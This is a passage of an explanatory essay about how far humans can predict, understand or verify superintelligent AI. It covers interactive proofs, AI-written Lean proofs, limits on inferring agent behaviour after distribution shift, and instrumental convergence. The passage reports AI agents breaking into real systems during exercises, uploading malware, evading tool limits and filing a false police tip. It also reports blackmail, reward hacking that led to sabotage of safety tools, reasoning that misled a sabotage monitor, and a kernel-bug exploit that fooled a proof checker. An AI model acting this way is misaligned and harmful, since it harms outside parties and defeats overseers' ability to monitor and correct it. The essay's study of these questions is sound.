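The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure altogether. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) goes roughly like this:

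1. A single simple machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
2. A person with pencil and paper can do whatever that machine does.
3. Thinking is a kind of computation.
4. So no mind can have a thought that is in principle out of our reach.

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". On his view, a superintelligence could beat us only in speed and memory, and we could make up the difference with our own computers.

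Premise 1 has solid mathematics behind it, but carrying out a thought is different from understanding it. Someone who worked through Deep Blue's program by hand would produce all of its moves and might learn nothing about chess. Similarly, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of code. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 24 years to read it. They could then confirm that every step was valid and still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

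Deutsch could reply that by understanding something he meant having an explanation of it, not going through the steps, and that good explanations are usually far shorter than the things they explain. That is often so, but nothing guarantees that a short explanation exists. There are 2^n strings of n zeros and ones, but fewer than 2^(n−10) possible binary descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has such a description. A superintelligence's reasons wouldn't be random strings and would presumably contain plenty of pattern, but some might still have no explanation short enough for a person to get through in a lifetime.

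As Hanson pointed out in the 1998 debate, groups of people understand things that none of their members does. A thousand readers could get through those 17 million lines in about six working days, but whether any of them would then see why the hypothesis is true depends on how well they could summarise their parts for each other. People could also expand their memories, but the unknowability claim is about humans as they are now, and people with much larger memories might count as post-singularity intelligences themselves.

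Knowing what it is like to be another creature is different from predicting its behaviour. The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the example of a bat in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Zoologists can explain how a bat's sonar works and often predict what the bat will do, but they still don't know what perceiving by sonar is like for it. Bats aren't smarter than we are, so superior intelligence can't explain this gap. Bostrom made a similar point in the debate. If posthumans filled the universe with the greatest possible bliss, we might be as unable to imagine it as goldfish are to imagine our lives, but we could still usefully predict much of what posthumans do. So we may well be unable to know what it is like to be a superintelligence, but that is no reason to think we can't predict its behaviour.

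### Predicting, understanding and checking

People can know about a mind's work by predicting it, understanding it, or checking it. Predicting it means saying in advance what the mind will do or bring about. Understanding it means seeing why it works, clearly enough to use the idea elsewhere. Checking it means only finding out whether it is correct.

None of these requires the others. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from long records without knowing what causes them. Geologists understand why earthquakes happen but can't predict when the next one will happen. Anyone who can multiply can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97, even if they don't know how someone found those factors.

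Chess can be used to test whether people can understand a system that outplays them. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players didn't already have, and to teach them to four grandmasters.

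The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero chose a different move from an earlier, slightly weaker version of itself. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger for the preferred lines, and treated each one as a candidate concept. They dropped candidates that human games could explain about as well as AlphaZero's own games. They tested the rest by having a weaker network study example positions for each concept. A concept passed if the network then got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

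The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied similar positions together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new ones. The scores give the share of positions they solved:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average score rose from 24% to 46%. This is encouraging, but the study was small. Each player saw only about a dozen positions per round, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was one extra solution. There was also no control group, so practice or an easier final round might explain part of the improvement.

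Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters only concepts that another network had learned from examples, so we can infer little from the results about the concepts the researchers discarded. Even after studying, the grandmasters got more than half of the positions wrong. People can learn something from a mind that far outplays them, but we don't know how much of what it knows they can't learn.

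### How a weak checker can trust a powerful prover

Checking can work across a much wider gap in ability. Computer scientists study this using a prover, who has unlimited computing power and may lie, and a checker, who has little computing power but can ask questions and toss coins. In an interactive proof, their conversation lets the checker accept true answers and almost always catch false ones.

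Suppose you are colour-blind, and a stranger tells you that one of two balls is red and the other green, though they look the same to you. You show the stranger one ball in each hand, then put your hands behind your back and toss a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. You show them again and ask whether you swapped. The stranger can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, you can be convinced that the colours differ without ever seeing the difference.

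A similar method works for calculations. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

and suppose that the checker wants to know what it adds up to when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the right answer is 11. The checker could easily work this out, but the point is to see how they could avoid it. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

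1. The prover claims that the total is 11 and sends the formula s(x) = 2 + 7x, which should be what g adds up to over the two values of y. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The checker picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 5, and works out that s(5) = 37. The prover must now show that g(5, y) adds up to 37. The prover sends t(y) = 11 + 15y, and the checker confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
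3. The checker picks a random y, say 8, and works out that t(8) = 131, which leaves a remainder of 30. Putting x = 5 and y = 8 into the original formula gives 1 + 10 + 120 = 131, so the remainders match and the checker accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover lies and claims that the total is 12. They need a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 2 + 8x. The true formula is 2 + 7x. Two different straight lines agree in at most one place, so these two almost certainly differ at the random x. If x is 5, the prover has to defend a total of 42 when the real one is 37. To do that, they need another false line, with the same risk of being caught. The prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 2 in 101, and the checker can make it as small as they like by using a prime number larger than 101.

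With two variables, the method saves no work. But with a hundred variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, far too many for any computer to add one by one, while the conversation takes only a hundred rounds. The checker does simple arithmetic in each round and leaves all the hard work to the prover.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, used this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that a fast checker can settle through such a conversation. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether White wins with perfect play from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A perfect player could therefore convince a weak one that White is winning, and the weak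 player might still not know how to win.

The theorem assumes that the question is precise, that the prover can't foresee the coin tosses, and that the checker makes no mistakes, although real checkers do make them.

### Proofs that people have checked but not understood

For mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean does a similar job without the conversation. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced a great deal of mathematics to check.

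OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and its October release covered 372 of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the 372 came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. None of the three withdrawn proofs had a Lean version, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

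A valid proof of the wrong statement is useless, so it matters whether the formal statement matches the original. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four tests for AI-written Lean code, which include comparing the two statements and making sure the proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that does the final checking. It reports that, as of November, people had not yet applied the tests systematically in many cases, including OpenAI's release. Torres notes that the Lean and Mathlib communities later applied all four to the Riemann proof.

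Bugs in proof checkers are a practical worry. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you will always reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, through an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after someone reported the problem. But the episode shows how a strong prover could fool a checker by exploiting a bug in its software, without contradicting any theorem about interactive proofs.

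Lean now comes with four additional checkers. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, whose checking method has been proved consistent, provided that set theory is. Claude wrote both con-leche and the consistency proof, under heavy human supervision. Relying on con-leche alone to check Claude's own work on the Riemann hypothesis would have been a serious weakness, but Lean's official kernel and several checkers from other people also accepted the proof from that work. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checks on an inert copy of that proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

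The Riemann hypothesis is easy to state: all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the line with real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). But the proof was likely longer than all the Lean code humans had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

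So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. His November 22 draft is 265 pages long and depends on thirteen hypotheses that he states in classical terms but doesn't prove outright.

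Some of the difficulty was unnecessary, though. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. It proves the same theorems and passed the same kinds of check. At ten seconds a line, it would take five or six weeks to read instead of 24 years, though its lines may well be harder to read. Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was also a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the real length is about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge deliberately let the proof grow because he finds big numbers funny. He expects most of it to be unnecessary in the end. The proof's length was therefore partly padding, which misled people who took it as a sign of superhuman depth.

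Mathematicians who tried to read the October papers had mixed experiences. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He said he was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

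Even a readable paper may present a different argument from the one the computer checked. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the result, but someone who studies the paper to understand that result may be studying an argument nobody has verified.

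De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that a proof nobody understands isn't really a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. This is partly a dispute about a word, since checking can show that the theorem is true whatever we call the code. But they are right that something is missing, because checking gives mathematicians only the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 cases, they could use those ideas to do all sorts of new things.

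This record fits Vinge's milder claim better than his strong one. The proofs are harder to understand than most earlier mathematics, but experts have recognised some of the ideas in them, and others may become clearer as people rewrite the proofs. The Riemann proof has been public for only about two weeks, so it is far too soon to conclude that nobody will ever understand it. But Claude helped to shorten it and to write Rubinstein's guide, so human understanding may increasingly depend on explanations from AI. The systems that wrote these proofs are also not superintelligences, and a superintelligence's proofs might be much harder to follow.

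### Questions that checking can't settle

In all these cases, someone could say in advance exactly what would count as a correct answer. Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, people could attain any goal that they can state and whose success they can measure objectively, but in his 1998 replies he accepted that some clear goals would remain out of reach. Even where the suggestion holds, it leaves out much of what people would want to know about a superintelligence.

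Checking a smarter mind's proof would not reveal its goals. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is equally valid whether its author wanted to help mathematicians or to win their trust for some other purpose. To prove that the mind itself will never act against human interests, someone would first have to define those interests as precisely as mathematicians have defined the zeta function, and would need an exact description of the mind and of the situations it might face. Nobody knows how to do this. If the definition were faulty, a checker could still confirm that a program satisfies it, and people might then trust the program more than they should.

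Advice is difficult for a different reason. Suppose that a superintelligence recommends a reform of a country's schools and predicts that the country will be richer and more stable in forty years. People can check its arithmetic and sources, and compare its forecasts for the first few years with what happens. But they can't check the forty-year prediction until a generation has gone through the new schools, and even then they won't know for certain how the country would have done without the reform. The reform might also have a serious side effect that the superintelligence didn't mention, and people wouldn't discover it by checking every sentence it wrote.

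## What observed behaviour reveals about later behaviour

A country that can't check a forty-year prediction will probably ask how good the adviser's earlier advice was. It would be inferring that a system which behaved well in the situations people saw will behave well in new ones, or that a stronger successor will. That inference holds only if the new situation resembles the old ones in whatever produced the behaviour, and the system or its successor hasn't changed in that respect.

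Repeating a test supports neither premise. If a system gets through 1,000 runs of a test without misbehaving, its rate of misbehaviour in that test is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 clean runs would happen only about one time in twenty. A million clean runs would lower that limit to 0.0003%, but the limit would still apply only to that test, and the system may later encounter something the test left out. Researchers call this difference between the situations in which a system was trained or observed and those it encounters later "distribution shift". KataGo played for years before anyone tried the ring attack against it.

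### How much one can deduce after a shift

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), of Google DeepMind, worked out what an observer who has seen a system's choices before a shift can deduce about its choices afterwards. They assume that the system acts on an internal causal model, which is a set of equations that gives each variable in terms of other variables and some hidden factors. To predict the effect of fixing a patient's blood pressure, for example, you replace the equation for blood pressure with the fixed value and work out the other variables. The system need only act as if it contained these equations. They also assume that it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, where utility, Y, is a number between 0 and 1.

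They also assume that the system is "grounded" in its training environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision there are correct. The observer can see what follows each decision, including the utility, but can't see the system's internal model. These assumptions are generous, since they give the observer unlimited data about a competent system whose goal is known.

The system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better under every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

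Now suppose that something sets a group of variables Z to the value z, and that the system sees a context c, such as a patient's age. For each decision d, look at the training cases in which the system took d. Let a(d) be the share of those cases that had both c and z, m(d) the average utility in that share, and u(d) the share in which Z had some value other than z. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the system is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, d and d\*, for which

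L(d) − H(d\*) > 0

where

L(d) = m(d) · a(d) / (a(d) + u(d))

H(d\*) = (m(d\*) · a(d\*) + u(d\*)) / (a(d\*) + u(d\*))

L(d) is the lowest expected utility that d could have after the change under any model that fits the data, and H(d\*) is the highest that d\* could have. In the cases that u counts, nobody saw what would have happened if Z had been z, so L(d) is calculated with the worst possible outcomes for those cases and H(d\*) with the best. If L(d) is greater than H(d\*), the system won't choose d\*. If no pair of decisions passes this test, then each decision in any pair has the higher expected utility under some model that fits the data. Strong predictability requires the test to eliminate every decision but one.

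### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues apply the theorem to an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. Their blood pressure is coded as 0 or 1, and utility is 1 if the patient ends up healthy. The hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. The table gives the results of treatment 0 and then treatment 1, first in training and then under two internal models of what the second drug would do.

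| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Results in training | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill, healthy | ill, healthy | ill, healthy |
| 2 | 0 | ill, healthy | ill, ill | healthy, ill |
| 3 | 0 | healthy, ill | ill, healthy | healthy, ill |
| 4 | 1 | healthy, healthy | healthy, healthy | healthy, healthy |
| 5 | 0 | ill, ill | ill, healthy | healthy, ill |
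| Share healthy | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The system would choose treatment 1 if it had model A and treatment 0 if it had model B. An observer would expect treatment 1, because it did better in training overall and, among patients whose blood pressure was already 1, it worked every time, while treatment 0 worked half the time. But both models fit the training results exactly, so the observer can't find out which one the system has by watching it for longer in the old conditions. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1.

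There is no context here, so the denominators in the formula equal 1. Blood pressure was 1 in 40% of training cases, which leaves 60% unknown. Treatment 1 could do as badly as 0.4 and treatment 0 as well as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, a difference of −0.4. Conversely, treatment 0 could do as badly as 0.2 and treatment 1 as well as 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, a difference of −0.8. Neither difference is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

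Suppose instead that blood pressure had been 1 in 90% of training cases. Suppose also that 70% of all patients had that blood pressure and got well on treatment 1, while 30% had it and got well on treatment 0. Then treatment 1 would be worth at least 0.7 and treatment 0 at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The observer could rule out treatment 0, and because there are only two treatments, the system would be strongly predictable.

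This standard is hard to meet. If the system's decisions don't affect Z, its behaviour can rule something out only if z occurred in more than half of the training cases. In practice, people predict a great deal from weaker evidence. Someone might reasonably find model A more plausible than model B and bet on treatment 1. But the data fit both models equally well, so their confidence has to come from their view of which models are plausible, and they should be able to defend that view.

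### What would narrow the range

More varied environments help the observer. If the system had also learned from a trial in which doctors gave patients the second drug, the observer could see from the results which model was wrong. A trial that changed only some of the variables would help too. Bellot and colleagues prove that each added environment either tightens the limits or leaves them unchanged.

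The other way to narrow the range is to learn about the system's internal model. Someone who knew all of it could work out what the system would choose. Partial knowledge also helps. For example, the range shrinks if the observer knows that no hidden factor links blood pressure to health once they account for a third factor that they can measure.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. In the medical example, if the system's beliefs may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities), the two differences fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The system might also have learned to pursue something that usually goes along with health instead of health. If that substitute is present at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, the observer can still put limits on the system's preferences. If the observer doesn't know how the two are related,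 they cannot infer anything from behaviour in training about what the system will prefer after the change. The same is true, whatever the data, if the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed but nobody has specified how.

People often also want to infer a system's intentions from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues show that this can be impossible even with perfect data. Any record of behaviour could have come from a system that believes its decisions are fair to some group, meaning that the group's members would have done no better as members of another.

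### From weaker systems to stronger ones

A stronger successor is a different system, and it will also meet situations that no predecessor met, because it can do things they couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes safety methods almost impossible to test properly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can try out their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity.
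2. A system that could overpower humanity would have options that the weaker ones lacked, so methods that worked on them might fail on it.
3. If the methods failed on it, people could not correct the mistake.
4. So the methods have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tried them.

Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes their summary: "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She objects that this assumes present AI is too different from superintelligence for us to learn anything useful by studying it. If AI improves in steps, even fairly quick ones, people can apply what they learn from each generation to the next and get more than one try. She notes that most people who work on the problem expect this kind of continuity, and that this is why they work on it. She agrees that we shouldn't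 expect a technique that worked on a small model from 2023 to work on much more capable systems.

Forecasts differ on how large the steps in AI capability will be. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that AI will pass quickly through the human level, as it did in Go, where programs took about a year to get from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* predicts that the first superhuman AI will be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, with rivals a few months behind. People could then ask other AI systems for help against one that went wrong. This is an objection to premise 3, because people can learn from a mistake that other systems can contain.

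Yudkowsky replied to Collier that his argument doesn't depend on AI improving suddenly. He is right that none of its four steps is about speed. Suppose a bank gives a clerk ten small promotions, and the keys to the vault come with the last one. The bank learns a lot about the clerk's work along the way. But if the clerk has been honest only because the sums were too small to be worth stealing, the clerk's behaviour through the first nine promotions looks exactly like an honest clerk's. In the theorem's terms, training never included the condition in which the AI could get away with misbehaving.

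However, the clerk could misjudge the moment and get caught over a smaller sum. Collier points out that even *AI 2027*, a scenario she considers relatively extreme, predicts that several competing AIs will become more power-seeking over years, which would give people plenty of chances to catch them. If progress is gradual, there will still be a first occasion on which a system could win, but earlier, clumsier attempts will be more likely, and the last system people can safely study will be more like the first one they can't.

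The two sides should therefore expect different things before then. If Collier is right, tests on one generation should predict how the next will behave, and repairs should hold in situations that nobody had in mind when making them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, we should see serious misbehaviour that tests didn't predict, and repairs that work mainly on the tests that prompted them. AI companies could make the comparison fairer by publishing, before they test each new model, how often they expect it to misbehave. A long run of good predictions would favour Collier's side but wouldn't settle the matter, because every prediction would be about a system that couldn't overpower us.

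The record so far is mixed. In Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic claims that blackmail has disappeared from newer Claude models, which supports Collier's position. But in later case studies on its alignment blog, Anthropic describes AI agents that altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. The improvement on the old tests did not rule out failures in other situations.

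Training can also change behaviour that nobody was checking. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model trained on programming tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools. Nobody had trained or told it to do any of these things. According to the research paper's title, the change came from reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

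### When a model thinks it is in a test

Tests of dangerous actions have to be safe, so they are usually run in simulations. If a system can tell that it is in a simulation, the tests don't show how it will behave when it can tell that the situation is real. People usually worry that a system will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. But in 2026 Anthropic had to deal with models that attacked real targets while stating that everything around them was simulated.

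In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public site where most people get Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

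Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this as the explanation for its behaviour. In September the company withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The model might have sincerely believed that nothing was real, or it might have leaned towards that belief because it allowed the task to continue, and either would explain the same behaviour.

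To separate these explanations, researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the exercise and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When questioned afterwards, the model was also more willing to admit possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The experiments applied the theorem's lesson by putting the model in more varied environments. Their results count against the sincere explanation but do not quite rule it out.

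Other models behaved differently in the same kind of situation. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised from the start that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the exercise allowed this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

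Both sides can cite the assessment. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same faults, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Lessons from one generation seem to have helped with the next, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so their real-world rate may be higher or lower than 30%.

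### Unintended actions in ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

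In the strangest case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026). Nothing suggests that it wanted to mislead the police. It was following its instructions on a page where nobody would have wanted it to, and it is hard to see how a list of tests written in advance would have included that page.

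Bad behaviour sometimes carries over more reliably than good behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity exercise with Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. So the model's recklessness wasn't limited to one badly configured test. A single failure is also enough to prove that a system can fail in that way, whereas no number of successes can prove that it can't.

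### Reading internal states

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal activity, as in the study that extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero. If this worked well enough, we could learn what we can't learn from behaviour. An observer who could read the medical system's internal model would know whether it was A or B before any patient took the second drug.

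Results so far fall far short of a full account of a model's internal workings. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes a pattern of activity that Anthropic's researchers found in an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and called a "desperation" signal. It rose when the model was under pressure, and it made blackmail and cheating more likely. Such a signal could in principle warn of trouble in situations that no test had covered. But it is only one influence on the model's choices, and its name is the researchers' interpretation.

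Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity during the break-in and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This supports the other experiments but wouldn't be enough by itself. The model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it can mislead. Anthropic found that monitoring software designed to detect sabotage and recklessness in that reasoning would have missed the break-in, because the reasoning led the software to treat the environment as simulated.

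Internal readings are also subject to distribution shift. Researchers learn what a signal means by comparing it with what a model does in situations they can observe. The same signal may mean something else in a new situation, or be missing from a successor that has learned to represent things differently. Researchers can repeat the comparison for each new model, which is a good reason to prefer gradual progress. But they will have no earlier example of a successful attempt to overpower humanity, the action that matters most.

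## Predictions drawn from what any capable agent would do

One way to predict a superintelligence's behaviour without examples of that behaviour is to find statements that hold for every sufficiently capable agent, whatever it wants and however it works. Such a statement would apply whatever kind of mind the builders produce, just as a theorem about all triangles applies to a triangle nobody has seen. But minds vary in more ways than triangles do, and most of the proposed statements hold only for "nearly all" capable agents, which is hard to define precisely.

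### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would seek. The first is design. If engineers can give it a lasting goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. The second is inheritance. A digital copy of a human brain might keep the person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The third is what he calls convergent instrumental reasons. Some means are useful for almost any end, so we may be able to predict that an agent will seek them even if we know almost nothing about its ends.

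Bostrom had already tried this kind of forecasting in the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. He also proposed a "track hypothesis", in which the builders give the superintelligence their values and it becomes powerful enough to rearrange matter to suit those values. Each value would lead to its own end state, such as a universe containing as much pleasure as possible, and once the world was on the track to one of these states, it would stay on it. Forecasting the far future would then require only a short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears.

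The track hypothesis depends on the builders giving a superintelligence the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom thought that it would take a serious mistake to give one unintended values, and he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one that wanted to turn the universe into park benches. By 2012 he thought it was probably easier, technically, to build one that cared only about the digits of pi than one that cared about human welfare. If so, the list of possible end states is no longer short, because it has to include the results of all the ways engineers might fail.

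### Any intelligence with any goal

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. The argument for it is brief:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. A search for the best means can serve any end.
3. So a high level of intelligence doesn't rule out any particular final goal.

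A chess engine illustrates premise 2. If you reverse the sign of the number it is designed to maximise, it will use the same search to look just as thoroughly for ways to get checkmated.

The thesis has exceptions. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and goals so complicated that the agent could hardly function while keeping track of them. He points out that anyone who denies the thesis for the remaining goals must believe that there is some goal no efficient agent could have, even if a rich society spent a million years trying to build an agent with that goal. They must also believe that the society itself would be incapable of pursuing the goal, however strongly motivated it was. Together, these claims seem very hard to believe.

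A critic could reject premise 1 by saying that real intelligence includes wisdom about what is worth wanting. Bostrom doesn't need to dispute this definition, because a system that plans superbly but lacks wisdom would still be powerful, and people would still want to know what it will do.

The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so no probability follows from it. It could be true whether every superintelligence ever built were kind or every one were cruel, as long as the other sort was possible. To get a probability, you need to know how the builders choose among the possible minds. A chess engine that tries to lose is as easy to make as one that tries to win, but a customer who buys a chess program can be fairly sure that it will try to win. Armstrong makes a similar point about AI developers, whose methods will probably aim at a narrow range of possible goals. He regards the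 thesis mainly as a warning to them that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. It is a good answer to people who say that a superintelligence would be kind because it would be clever, but it is not a reason to expect cruelty.

### Means that suit almost any end

Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents tend to do:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, having certain things makes success more likely.
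2. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to notice this.
3. So many intelligent agents will probably seek those things.

Bostrom lists five such things and gives exceptions to each.

| Means | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working for its goal | A copy can carry on instead |
| Keeping its present goals | Its later self will still pursue them | Others will only make a deal with an agent that changes its goals |
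| Better thinking | It makes better decisions | Good advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than it brings in |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | The agent can't use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

The sea squirt is a natural example of the third exception. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

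Even where the argument works, it predicts only that the agent will seek these things. The agent may seek them in ways nobody would think of, which is another case of Vingean uncertainty.

The argument becomes alarming only if the agent wants resources without limit and people are in the way. Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology and no rivals would often want more resources, because it could launch one self-copying probe and have the copies collect them. An agent that cared about a single planet could still use distant matter to defend it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake. Bostrom is more cautious about a world with several superintelligences, where he says strategy complicates matters in ways people don't yet fully understand.

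### An agent with random desires

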